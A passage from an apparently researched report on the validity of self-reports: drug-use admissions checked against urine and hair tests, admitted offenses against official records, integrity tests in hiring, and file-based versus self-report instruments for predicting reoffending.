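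Steinhoff and colleagues suggest that researchers studying similar groups could multiply the self-reported rate of cocaine use by 1.4 to correct for underreporting. *Words versus Strands* (2024), which retested 761 of the participants at about age 24, shows that this correction can quickly go out of date. The share with cocaine in their hair had risen from 9 to 23 percent, and the shortfall in reported use had doubled to 60 percent, so the multiplier would have to be 2.5. People who had underreported at 20 tended to do so again.

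### What arrestees admit

The US government began comparing arrestees' answers about drug use with urine tests in 1987, according to the National Institute of Justice, and its last national program ended in 2013. *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report* (Hunt, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the final year, when interviewers questioned men in booking facilities in Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, New York and Sacramento. They told each man that the urine sample was voluntary and that nobody could connect his answers or test results to his name. They asked about drug use in the past 3, 7 and 30 days so that analysts could match the answers to how long each drug stays detectable in urine.

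| Drug | All men whose answer matched the test | Men testing positive who admitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 83% | 83% |
| Methamphetamine | 95% | 63% |
| Heroin and other opiates | 94% | 50% |
| Cocaine | 87% | 38% |

The second column of figures gives the sensitivity, which is the relevant measure of whether users admit their use. Hunt and colleagues suggest that men admitted using marijuana more readily because it carries less stigma. The opiate figure may understate the men's honesty, since the test also reacts to codeine and morphine, and some who denied using heroin may have taken only a painkiller.

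Candor also varied by place. In Chicago, 65 percent of those who tested positive for opiates admitted using them, compared with 22 percent in Atlanta, where fewer men tested positive. Young men with cocaine or opiates in their urine were less likely to admit it than older men. In Atlanta, users became much less willing to admit using marijuana, cocaine and heroin over the years of the program. Without urine tests, researchers could have mistaken that change for a fall in drug use.

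### The same question in different settings

Some groups are much more forthcoming. *Crystal methamphetamine use in British Columbia, Canada* compared answers and urine tests for 877 people at harm reduction services, which try to make drug use safer without requiring people to stop. Of those who tested positive for methamphetamine, 86 percent had reported using it in the past three days. In *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use to ascertain validity*, a study of young female sex workers in Cambodia, 89 percent of those who tested positive for similar drugs had reported using them. But in *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test*, which covers the pilot phase of a large Iranian health study, only 22 of the 147 people who tested positive (15 percent) had reported drug use.

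The consequences of admitting drug use probably explain much of this difference. People who visit a harm reduction service have more or less disclosed their drug use by going there, while an Iranian who admits it to a health researcher is revealing a crime in a country with severe drug laws. The studies also asked about different drugs, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the setting.

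A denial can be less reliable in the more candid group. In British Columbia, 35 percent of those who denied recent methamphetamine use tested positive for it. In Iran, 12 percent of those who denied drug use tested positive. The difference arose because drug use was much more common in the Canadian group, where about 77 percent had methamphetamine in their urine, while about 14 percent of the Iranians tested positive for any drug.

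### Children and adolescents

Studies of adolescents have produced very different results. Akers and colleagues (1983) compared Iowa students' answers about smoking with saliva tests and judged 95 to 96 percent of them accurate. *Does a mindfulness-augmented version of the German Strengthening Families Program* reports that the same research team had earlier checked adolescents' answers against urine tests and found underreporting of 0.4 to 14 percent, depending on the substance. These figures are weaker evidence of honesty if they include many adolescents who had nothing to admit.

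Wade, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Concordance between substance use self-report and hair analysis in community-based adolescents*, found almost no agreement between the two measures. They analyzed 1,390 hair samples from American children aged 9 to 13, most of whom they had selected for their high risk of drug use. In 136 cases the child reported using a substance, beyond a sip or puff, and in 145 cases the hair tested positive, but only 23 cases were in both groups.

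Very few of these mismatches are clear evidence of lying. The children described the past year, while their hair covered only about three months and could not reveal use as light as a single drink or joint. Interviewers skipped any drug that a child had never heard of, so some of the children whom the researchers counted as denying use had not been asked about it. Other people's smoke may also explain some of the mismatches. About 6 percent of samples contained chemicals from cannabis, but only 2 percent contained the one that confirms that a person consumed it. That chemical binds poorly to hair, however, so a child whose sample lacked it may still have used cannabis.

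The interviewers had promised the children that not even their parents would see the answers. They also asked about a fictional drug, and no child claimed to have used it, which suggests that few said yes carelessly or to show off.

Researchers can sometimes tell without a test that a person has given a false answer. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* describes adolescents who reported having used a drug and later denied it. If both answers concern lifetime use, at least one must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

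### People who do not know what they took

Fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, often turns up in drugs that dealers sell as something else. In *Fentanyl Exposure and Detection Strategies Utilized by Clinical Trial Participants*, researchers tested 240 people at a Chicago program that supplies clean syringes. Urine tests found fentanyl in 225 of them, but 154 of the 240 had reported no use of fentanyl or drugs containing it in the past year. At least 139 of those 154 answers (90 percent) were wrong, because only 15 people tested negative. Participants mostly judged whether a drug contained fentanyl by how strong it felt or how it looked and tasted, and only 14 percent used test strips.

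These people were seeking treatment for opioid use, so most had little reason to hide one particular opioid. *Attitudes and experiences with fentanyl contamination of methamphetamine* provides better evidence that such errors are often honest. All 16 participants who tested positive for fentanyl without reporting recent use had admitted to taking methamphetamine, and their urine confirmed it. But nine of the 16 also had cocaine in their urine, which only three had reported, so either their drugs also contained cocaine or some of them were selective about what they reported.

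People who unknowingly take fentanyl can easily overdose and die. Lorvick, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Just another thing for me to stress off of*, found fentanyl in the urine of 17 of 58 people who had not reported using it in the past month, and described how they reacted to the result. Of the arrestees interviewed in San Diego in 2022, 35 percent said they had unknowingly used a drug that they later believed contained fentanyl, according to Times of San Diego's *More than half of all adults arrested in 2022 tested positive for meth* (2023).

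### When the test is wrong

*Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival* shows how much hair tests can miss. The tests detected cocaine in 53 of the 141 festival-goers who reported using it, cannabis in 47 of 224 and methamphetamine in 1 of 59. People have little reason to invent drug use in a confidential study, so many had more likely taken too little to detect, or had bought something weak or fake. Treating the hair test as the truth would mean counting 177 of the 224 reports of cannabis use as false.

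Laboratories also have to decide how much of a substance counts as a positive result. The German researchers required 50 nanograms of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, per milliliter of urine. A lower cutoff detects more light smokers but also more people who have only breathed someone else's smoke. In hair tests, the result can also depend on hair color. Some drugs bind to the pigment in dark hair, so two people who used the same amount of cocaine could get different results.

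Quick tests can give a positive result for the wrong drug. *An investigation of drug use among first-time arrestees from 25 county jails* (Schumacher, Ahsan and colleagues, 2025) found that 93.5 percent of urine samples positive for either amphetamine or methamphetamine were positive for both, probably because the test for one reacts to the other. The jails did not send samples to a laboratory for confirmation. Wade and colleagues had the hair samples in their study washed and retested, which reduced the number of unexplained positives from 163 to 145.

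Refusals are another source of error, since people who expect to test positive have the most reason to refuse. In the early months of an Australian program, 565 of the 814 detainees who agreed to an interview also gave urine, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology (2020). Refusals could have had little effect on the results in San Diego, where 300 of 305 arrestees completed the interview and gave a usable sample, according to SANDAG's *2022 Adult Arrestee Drug Use in the San Diego Region*.

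### Comparing admitted offenses with official files

In *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime*, Thornberry and Krohn list three ways to measure crime on a large scale: official data, surveys of victims, and surveys that ask people about their own offenses. Since most crimes leave no chemical trace to test for, researchers usually check answers to the last kind of survey against police or court files.

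Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis (1981) questioned Seattle adolescents, some with police or court records and some without. Answers about contacts with the police and courts correlated with their official records at 0.70 to 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. For answers about delinquent acts, the correlation was around 0.60. The second correlation should be lower, because an honest adolescent will report thefts that the police never heard about.

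Individual offenses are hard to match to police records because a teenager may report a gang fight that the police recorded as disturbing the peace. Huizinga and Elliott (1986) therefore used two matching standards with participants in the National Youth Survey, an American study. When they required a close match, the youths had failed to report 32 percent of the offenses for which police had arrested them. When they accepted any reported offense that could have led to the arrest, the figure fell to 22 percent.

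Adults make errors in both directions, leaving out recorded offenses and reporting ones that are not on record. *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women* compared about 100 women's answers with official records five years after treatment. Among those with a recorded theft, 34 percent did not report one, while 28 percent of those without a recorded theft reported one. The women's answers were less accurate for single years, missing between 36 and 78 percent of recorded thefts. Some women had presumably remembered the offense but put it in the wrong year.

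Researchers disagree about whether some groups answer less accurately. In the Seattle study, the correlation between admitted offenses and official records was 0.35 for Black boys and between 0.58 and 0.65 for the other groups. Huizinga and Elliott also found more underreporting among Black males. But in Pittsburgh, Farrington and colleagues (1996) found no consistent difference in how well Black and white boys' answers predicted later court cases. They also found that Black boys were more likely than white boys to admit that the police had caught them.

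A low correlation between self-reports and police records may be due to inaccurate records. If police arrest Black boys for behavior they overlook in white boys, the records will be a poorer guide to what Black boys have done, and even perfectly honest answers will match the records less well.

### Crimes that never reach the files

Suppose that police trace 5 percent of thefts to the thief. Someone who has stolen once then has a 5 percent chance of having a record. If detections are independent, someone who has stolen ten times has a chance of

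1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

Of 100 such people, 60 would have no record. If half of the 100 admitted to stealing, a survey would find more thieves than the files would, even though the other half lied. A researcher who judged the answers against the files would count many true admissions as errors.

Friends may know about crimes that the police do not, so their accounts can help check self-reports of offenses that never led to an arrest. Gold (1970) questioned young people whose friends had said they committed delinquent acts. Of these young people, 72 percent admitted to such acts, 17 percent concealed them, and the remaining cases were unclear. The friends may have been wrong about some of the acts.

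### What confidentiality changes

Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis also tested whether privacy made adolescents more honest. They randomly assigned the adolescents to an interview or a questionnaire, with or without their names, and no version was consistently better. This seems to conflict with the finding that the British soldiers answered more frankly on an anonymous form. Perhaps the adolescents had little to fear from researchers even when they gave their names. In drug surveys, people tend to admit a little more on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer, and to admit the least over the telephone.

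A promise of confidentiality also has to be believable. The arrestees in the 2013 program were promised confidentiality in a booking facility shortly after their arrest, and most of the cocaine users still denied using cocaine.

The randomized response technique protects people even if they distrust the researcher. Each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If 600 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 100 came from the 500 people who got tails, so about 20 percent of the group has done what the question asks about. The researcher learns little about any individual, because a yes raises the chance that the person has done it only from 20 to 33 percent.

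Officials have to act on individual answers, and the people they question know this. In the 25 jails that Schumacher and colleagues studied, health staff tried to identify new arrivals who might suffer dangerous withdrawal, and requested urine only from people who admitted drug use or otherwise seemed at risk. About 29 percent of arrestees took the test in 2023, and three quarters of those in the main sample were positive. In 2013, when researchers sought urine from male arrestees regardless of what they said about drugs, between 63 and 83 percent tested positive, depending on the city.

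The jails therefore probably missed many users, although the two groups differed in year, place and sex, and some people in the jails may have refused the test. An arrestee who depends on heroin has a good reason to tell a jail nurse, since they may not get treatment for withdrawal otherwise. Someone who used cocaine at the weekend has much less to gain from telling, and the jails' data could not show how many such people had denied it.

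## Screening job applicants with integrity questionnaires

A store hiring cashiers can't investigate every applicant as DCSA would, and since December 1988 federal law has barred most private employers in the US from using lie detectors. Before the ban, examiners gave about four million polygraph tests a year, 70 to 80 percent of them to screen job applicants, according to FindLaw. Many employers switched to integrity tests, which are questionnaires meant to identify people likely to steal or cause other trouble at work. By 1990 about 6,000 organizations were giving up to five million integrity tests a year.

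The regulations under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, in eCFR's *Title 29*, exempt government employers and do not count written "honesty" tests as lie detectors. They also forbid private employers to pretend to use a polygraph, which rules out the bogus pipeline, a method that encourages truthful answers by convincing people that a machine can detect their lies. A few states do restrict the written tests. Rhode Island, for example, does not let employers use them as the main basis for a hiring decision.

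### What the tests ask

Overt tests contain direct questions about theft and other misconduct, and about applicants' attitudes to them. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives "how honest are you?" as one example. Another question is whether taking small things home from work counts as stealing. Some overt tests also include questions about what applicants have stolen.

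Personality-based tests hide their purpose. Their questions include "do you make your bed?" and "how often do you blush?", and applicants may have to say whether they love to take chances. Publishers use such items to measure traits like reliability and to predict theft, absenteeism, drug use and violence. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones report in *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse* that scores on integrity tests in general are most closely related to conscientiousness.

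They also describe how one of the oldest overt tests, the Reid Report of 1951, grew out of the polygraph. It used questions that had seemed to distinguish honest from dishonest people during polygraph examinations.

### Why applicants give themselves away

An integrity test that asks job applicants about past theft can work even if nobody tells the whole truth, because the employer only needs the less reliable applicants to score somewhat worse than the others. For example, if everyone admits to a tenth of what they have stolen, those who stole the most still admit to the most.

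Applicants may also not know which answers will hurt them. Someone who thinks everybody takes pens home from the office may say so without feeling they have confessed to anything. The preferred answers to the personality items are even harder to guess, since few people would know how an employer wants them to answer a question about blushing.

### Two reviews with different answers

Researchers measure a test's validity by the correlation between people's scores and a criterion such as a supervisor's rating. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 such correlations, many from test publishers' unpublished files, in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), a report for a Defense Department center that studies personnel security. A journal published their findings as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*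 (2012), Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues selected studies by stricter standards, kept 104 and found much lower validity.

| What the test predicted | 1992 review | 2012 review |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Job performance, applicants followed over time | .41 | .18 |
| Misconduct, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct, other evidence | .32 | .15 (employee records), .11 (other people's reports) |

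The second row is the most relevant to hiring, because the researchers tested real applicants and measured their performance later. The .41 comes from 23 studies of supervisors' ratings, covering 6,674 people. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared these with 24 similar studies in the newer review, which also covered about 7,000 people.

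Both reviews adjusted their correlations upward to correct for inconsistent measurement of the outcome. The older review also corrected for range restriction, as did the newer one for its .18 figure, because the people an employer hires differ less from one another than the full applicant pool does. These corrections don't explain the disagreement, since the raw correlations behind the second row already differed, at .25 and .11.

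Theft was harder to predict than misconduct in general. When Ones and colleagues looked only at applicants followed over time and excluded self-reports, overt tests had a validity of .39 for misconduct of all kinds but only .13 for theft. That is a poor result for a store that buys the test mainly to prevent theft.

### Checking one questionnaire against another

Both reviews found much higher validity when people reported their own misconduct. A person who answers frankly on the test will probably answer frankly when a researcher asks about stealing, and a guarded person will look good both times. The two sets of answers can therefore agree closely even if many of them are false.

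In a hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, 400 steal. Half of the thieves admit it whenever they are asked, and the other half always deny it. None of the other 600 workers admits to stealing. The company catches one in ten thieves, whether they admit stealing or deny it.

| | Of 200 who admit theft on the test | Of 800 who deny it | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit theft in a later survey | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |
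| Really steal | 200 | 200 | .61 |
| Have a record of theft | 20 | 20 | .15 |

The test looks perfect against the self-report survey, because the same people lie on both, but nearly useless against the company's records, which count 360 thieves as honest. Its true validity is somewhere in between.

The older review shows signs of the first problem. Overt tests correlated .99 with employees' own accounts of general misconduct, against .46 for job applicants. No questionnaire predicts behavior that well, so the employees were probably answering much the same questions twice. In every study with a self-reported criterion, the researchers collected both sets of answers at about the same time. Some publishers leave questions about past theft out of the test score so that they can use the answers as the criterion.

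Undetected misconduct is just as serious a problem for the case against the tests. Ones and colleagues had no figures on the reliability of theft records, which is how well two independent sets of records would agree. They calculated that even if reliability were as low as .30, their .13 for theft would rise only to .20. In the invented company, where nine in ten thieves escape detection, reliability would be about .06. The same adjustment would then raise .13 to about .43, provided that people who do well on the test are no better at avoiding detection. Nobody knows what share of thefts employers detect, so the data on theft are compatible with either a weak test or a fairly good one.

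This uncertainty can't explain why the two reviews disagree about job performance, which supervisors can observe more easily than theft.

### The replies and the attempt to reconcile them

In the newer review, studies by test publishers, who had a commercial interest in the results, gave an average validity of .27 for job performance, compared with .12 for studies by other researchers. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, objected to the suggestion that publishers' studies were biased. They also questioned how the review had coded some statistics, and complained that it left out useful evidence, such as experiments and studies of whether misconduct fell after a workplace introduced a test.

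That last kind of study is weaker than it sounds. A store that starts testing applicants may install cameras in the same month, and the cameras could be what reduced theft. A fall in theft also would not show whether the people with the worst scores had been the thieves.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, who wrote the older review, also replied. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), they argued that the new review covered only part of the data and included scales that were not integrity tests. They thought the gap between publishers' results and those of other researchers could have innocent causes. For instance, publishers might have studied jobs in which their tests work best.

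Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, answered that the changes their critics wanted would make little or no difference to the results. They had obtained some of the studies used in the older review and found that only about 30 percent met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high validities, up to .80 when the criterion was a polygraph test. But the older review had also excluded polygraph results, so those studies cannot explain its estimate of .41.

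Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why two reviews disagreed about the validity of integrity tests by comparing only studies that followed applicants over time and did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that the choice of studies, the statistical adjustments and chance were unlikely explanations. Neither review had documented every figure it used, so they could not investigate further.

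The newer review is more credible because it set standards for the studies it accepted and drew about equally on publishers and other researchers. Its critics are right that poor data can also produce a low figure, but outsiders still can't check most of the evidence for the high one.

### What the correlations mean for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them would commit serious misconduct if hired. Suppose also that test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves. The table compares choosing applicants at random with choosing them by a test whose validity is .15, the 2012 figure for misconduct in employee records, or .42, the figure for self-reported misconduct.

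| | Random choice | Validity .15 | Validity .42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer hires the best-scoring 500: offenders hired | 100 | 83 | 53 |
| Employer rejects only the worst-scoring 100: offenders rejected | 20 | 28 | 45 |
| Employer rejects only the worst-scoring 100: others rejected | 80 | 72 | 55 |

Even the weaker test might be worthwhile for a large retailer, because hiring 17 fewer offenders for every 500 jobs could save more than a cheap questionnaire costs. The stronger test would prevent nearly half of the bad hires, but an employer should not expect that result in practice, because the .42 figure measures how well the tests predict what people admit.

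In both cases, most of the 100 people with the worst scores would have behaved well. Ones and colleagues reply that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject somebody, and that any valid test reduces the number of good people it rejects. They are right about the totals, since random choice would reject 400 good applicants when filling 500 jobs and the weaker test would reject 383. But an honest person who happens to score badly may fail similar tests at other employers, while being rejected at random by one store doesn't affect an applicant's chances at the next.

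Employers may also have a reason to use a test that barely works. According to OTA, publishers suggested that a company sued for negligent hiring could cite the test as evidence of careful screening.

### How much faking matters

Job applicants present themselves favorably on personality tests. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants across 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness. If scores follow a bell curve, about 67 percent of applicants would score higher than the average non-applicant. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in conscientiousness. But *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and as non-applicants,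 and it also found moderately better scores when a job was at stake.

Exaggeration makes a test less valid only when some people exaggerate more than others, because equal exaggeration would leave their ranking unchanged. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues examined 80 pairs of samples, each with one group that answered honestly and a second that had a reason or an instruction to fake. The second group's scores were 64 to 72 percent as valid as the first's. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found a larger loss in matched studies, where validity fell from .27 when little was at stake to .12 when a job was at stake.

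These results concern general personality tests, and evidence on integrity tests suggests the opposite. In the older review, integrity tests predicted supervisors' later ratings better for applicants (.41) than for current employees (.26). Ones and colleagues concluded that faking does not destroy validity. That seems fair, but the two groups came from different studies and may have differed in many ways besides their motive to fake. The .41 and .18 from the two reviews already include the effects of faking, because the test-takers were real applicants.

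Coaching could make faking more effective. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* reports an experiment in which some participants were given simple rules for answering the questions and for avoiding high scores on the scales meant to catch fakers. The coaching worked on the overt test. Test developers can make faking harder by asking people to choose between equally flattering statements, but *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025) warns that many methods of preventing faking have practical drawbacks or make the measurement worse in other ways.

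### What integrity tests add to ability tests

Many employers already test applicants' reasoning, so they need to know the incremental validity of an integrity test. Scores on the two kinds of test are almost unrelated. When that is so, their combined validity is

√(ability validity² + integrity validity²)

Ones and colleagues estimated that ability and integrity tests together had a validity of .65 for jobs of medium complexity, based on validities of .51 for ability tests and .41 for integrity tests. The combined validity was 27 percent higher than that of ability tests alone.

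Both numbers now look too high. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had adjusted too much for range restriction. Most validity studies test current employees, whom the employer usually chose by some other method, so their scores on the new test vary nearly as much as applicants' do. Researchers had nevertheless applied large adjustments from studies in which employers used the test to hire. Sackett and colleagues cut the estimate for ability tests to .31, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a later estimate of .23. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the reasoning about studies of current employees.

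The estimate for integrity tests also fell to .31, but for a different reason. Sackett and colleagues accepted the older review's data on range restriction and used a better formula, which raised that review's estimate from .41 to .44. They then averaged .44 with the newer review's .18. The average is a reasonable placeholder, but it is wrong if either review is roughly right.

If both tests have a validity of .31, their combined validity is .44. If the ability test has a validity of .23 and the integrity test .18, the combined validity is .29. Adding an integrity test to an ability test therefore raises validity by about 41 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second, and the second gain is the same as in the original estimate. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues, 2024) found that employers who combine several methods,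 such as integrity tests, structured interviews and questions about a person's background, generally lose little or no validity by dropping the ability test.

On the 2023 figures, the validity of integrity tests for job performance varies widely between settings, so an individual employer may do much better or worse than the average. About one employer in ten could expect a validity below .05.

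## Predicting violence and reoffending: records compared with the offender's account

A parole board usually knows more about a prisoner than a store knows about a job applicant, because police, courts and prisons may have kept files on the prisoner for years. Boards and courts often use a risk instrument, a fixed list of items that an assessor scores and adds up, to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Several of the best-known instruments rely mainly on the files and give the offender's own account little or no weight.

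### Where three instruments get their information

Static-99R estimates the risk that a man already charged with or convicted of a sex offense will commit another. Its ten items cover his age, relationships, criminal history and victims, and an evaluator can score them without meeting him. *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) requires an official record for the five criminal history items, with rare exceptions for people such as refugees whose records are unavailable. For the three victim items, evaluators may accept his account if it is more likely than not to be true.

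Assessors usually score the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) from files too. Its developers chose the 12 items for how well they predicted violence, whether or not a theory explained why. The items include behavior problems in elementary school, a history of alcohol problems and failure on an earlier release.

The original VRAG also includes the person's score on the Psychopathy Checklist, in which an assessor rates 20 characteristics such as habitual lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. The assessor normally interviews the person, but the manual also requires evidence from records or other people, and lets the assessor go by the file when it contradicts the interview. If a prisoner describes a steady working life and the file shows six dismissals, the assessor can base the rating on the dismissals.

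### Scoring an invented case

The table scores Static-99R for an invented man who is about to leave prison after assaulting a woman he did not know.

| Item | The man's history | Main evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 37 | Date of birth | 0 |
| Lived with a partner for two years | Says he did | His own account | 0 |
| Non-sexual violence, current conviction | None | Official record | 0 |
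| Non-sexual violence, earlier conviction | None | Official record | 0 |
| Earlier sex offenses | One charge, one conviction | Official record | 1 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | Two | Official record | 0 |
| Conviction for a non-contact sex offense | None | Official record | 0 |
| Any unrelated victim | Yes | Police report | 1 |
| Any stranger victim | Yes | Police report | 1 |
| Any male victim | None known | Police report | 0 |
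| **Total** | | | **3** |

A total of 3 puts him at the top of the "average risk" band, which runs from 1 to 3. The evaluator should try to confirm the relationship, but may accept a credible answer if that proves impossible. If a former landlord reported that the man had always lived alone, he would score 4 and move into the "above average" band. (The tally sheet in the 2017 manual reverses the points for this item. The manual's text and the *STATIC-99R Coding Form* both treat having lived with a partner as the lower-risk answer.)

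Honesty can also raise his score. If he mentioned a male victim in an ordinary interview and the evaluator believed him, he would gain a point. If he first mentioned the victim while preparing for a polygraph test, the evaluator would normally have to ignore the disclosure, even if he repeated it later in treatment, unless it was detailed enough for the police to investigate. The researchers who developed the scale did not use polygraph disclosures, and Phenix and colleagues warn that including them would inflate scores compared with those of the men in the original research.

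Other admissions can change how a conviction is classified. For example, a conviction for trespassing at night counts as a sex offense if the offender admits that he was spying on someone for sexual reasons.

### Why assessors prefer records

Prisoners have a motive to mislead a parole board. Walters (2006), in *Risk-Appraisal Versus Self-Report in the Prediction of Criminal Justice Outcomes*, mentions some who act courteous to win early release and others who fake psychological problems to get into a medical facility. Some offenders may also lack the insight to describe themselves accurately. For example, someone who has never felt much remorse may sincerely think they feel as much as anyone else.

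Nearly everyone who wants parole promises to stay out of trouble, so the promise does little to distinguish those who will from those who won't. A threat is more informative because it counts against the person making it. Phenix and colleagues advise evaluators to report a man's stated intention to harm his victims, but not to change his Static-99R score to reflect it. Adjusting the score weakens its research support and makes it less accurate.

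Courts also need scores that both sides can check. In one comparison of 1,973 files, clinicians and researchers gave the same Static-99 total in 64 percent of cases and were within a point of each other in 92 percent. (Static-99, the earlier version, differs from Static-99R only in how it scores age.) But records still leave some room for bias. In Texas hearings on whether to detain men as sexually violent predators, agreement, where 1 is perfect, was at least .84 between experts on the same side but around .60 between experts on opposing sides.

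Agreement between assessors is less certain for other instruments. CSG Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2020) reviewed 53 American studies and found only two that reported whether different assessors gave the same scores. Some instruments relied entirely on what offenders said about themselves.

### How well offenders' answers predict

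Walters tested the assumption that records work better. He combined 22 studies that had used both a risk instrument and a self-report questionnaire and then tracked people's later behavior. The instruments predicted reoffending modestly better, and the two methods predicted behavior in prison about equally well. Questionnaires on relevant subjects, such as criminal thinking, predicted reoffending about as well as the instruments did, so including general personality tests had lowered the overall result for self-report. Walters had helped develop measures of both kinds, so he had no obvious stake in either.

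In *What Works!*, French (2021) combined 263 studies covering more than a million adult offenders. The table shows the average correlation between risk scores and any kind of reoffending, grouped by where assessors got their information.

| Source of information | Results combined | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 299 | .31 |
| Files, interview and questionnaire | 37 | .29 |
| Files and interview | 137 | .25 |
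| Questionnaire only | 142 | .24 |

Files did somewhat better than questionnaires. Suppose half of a group reoffends and an instrument labels half of it high-risk. With a correlation of .31, 65.5 percent of the high-risk half and 34.5 percent of the others would reoffend. With a correlation of .24, the figures would be 62 and 38 percent. The results come from different instruments and different offenders, so they do not show that adding an interview to a file makes predictions worse.

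The Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ), developed by Loza, Kroner and colleagues, had the highest average correlation of any instrument in French's review. It asks offenders about matters such as their criminal history, childhood conduct, substance abuse and associates. Its average was .36, compared with .32 for the VRAG, .28 for Static-99 and .27 for the Psychopathy Checklist. But only 1,840 people had taken the SAQ in these studies, and the plausible range for its average, .28 to .43, overlapped with those of the other three. Static-99 was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to predict sexual offenses.

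The SAQ also compared well with other measures in an earlier five-year follow-up of 91 men from Canadian federal prisons. Its correlations with violent and general reoffending were both the highest or second highest of five measures, which included the VRAG and the Psychopathy Checklist. The questionnaire's developers have done some of the research on it themselves, including *A nine-year follow-up study on the predictive validity of the self-appraisal questionnaire* (MacTavish, Loza and Loza-Fanous, 2007).

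Other researchers have found less support for the SAQ. In an earlier study of drug dealers, Mitchell, Caudy and MacKenzie found that it did not predict reoffending. Their 2013 paper, *A reanalysis of the self-appraisal questionnaire*, used a larger sample and a longer follow-up and found that it modestly predicted new convictions, but three of its six subscales were still not reliable enough.

The SAQ's success is only partly evidence that offenders describe themselves accurately. Someone who reports five arrests is repeating what is already in the file and may see little point in lying.

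### How much the motive to look good matters

*Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures* (Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere, 2018) examined whether offenders who try to make a good impression also report fewer problems linked to crime. It used studies of a questionnaire designed, like the MMPI's Uncommon Virtues scale, to detect implausible claims, such as "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught."

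The correlation between image management and reported problems was −.16, or about −.07 after a correction for unpublished studies. Offenders who managed their image reported only slightly fewer problems. The correlation varied with what offenders were reporting on and whether they had an incentive to look good. Hildebrand and colleagues advise caution with self-reports of antisocial personality traits, especially when something is at stake.

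That caution matters because a parole hearing gives prisoners a very strong incentive to look good. The image scale is also a self-report, so a prisoner who recognizes its purpose can admit a few small faults while hiding serious ones. Personality tests lost much of their validity when a job was at stake, and a questionnaire that works in research could too if prisoners knew their answers would decide their release.

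### What answers add to the file

How much a questionnaire adds to the record depends on how much the two overlap. Suppose a file-based score correlates .31 with reoffending and a questionnaire correlates .24, as in French's averages. If the two are unrelated, together they correlate .39 with reoffending. If they correlate .50 with each other, the combined figure is only .33, barely above the .31 for the file-based score alone.

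In *The predictive and incremental validity of two self-report risk assessment measures*, Rodrigues, Seto and colleagues (2016) gave two questionnaires, the SAQ and one on criminal attitudes and associates, to 121 male offenders with mental health problems and followed them for a year. Each questionnaire predicted reoffending on its own. The attitudes and associates questionnaire also improved predictions based on the Level of Service Inventory, a standard assessment of risks and needs, but the SAQ did not significantly improve them. Rodrigues and colleagues thought this was because the SAQ measured much the same things as the inventory. Neither questionnaire improved the prediction of threats and assaults in custody.

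Asking offenders about their attitudes and associates could help because a criminal record may barely mention them. Someone might have joined or left a gang since their last arrest. Substance use can also change after the last entry in a file, though the urine tests of arrestees suggest that many users will deny it. A summary from PSEPC, then Canada's public safety department, describes a review of 131 studies in which changeable characteristics predicted reoffending as well as fixed ones did. French's more recent averages were less favorable to changeable characteristics, at .23 for instruments with only changeable items and .31 for those with only fixed ones.

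Assessors can also get current information from other people. *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism* added prison officers' ratings of behavior to three established instruments. Predictions of violent misconduct in prison improved from .64 to .67 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, where guessing scores .5.

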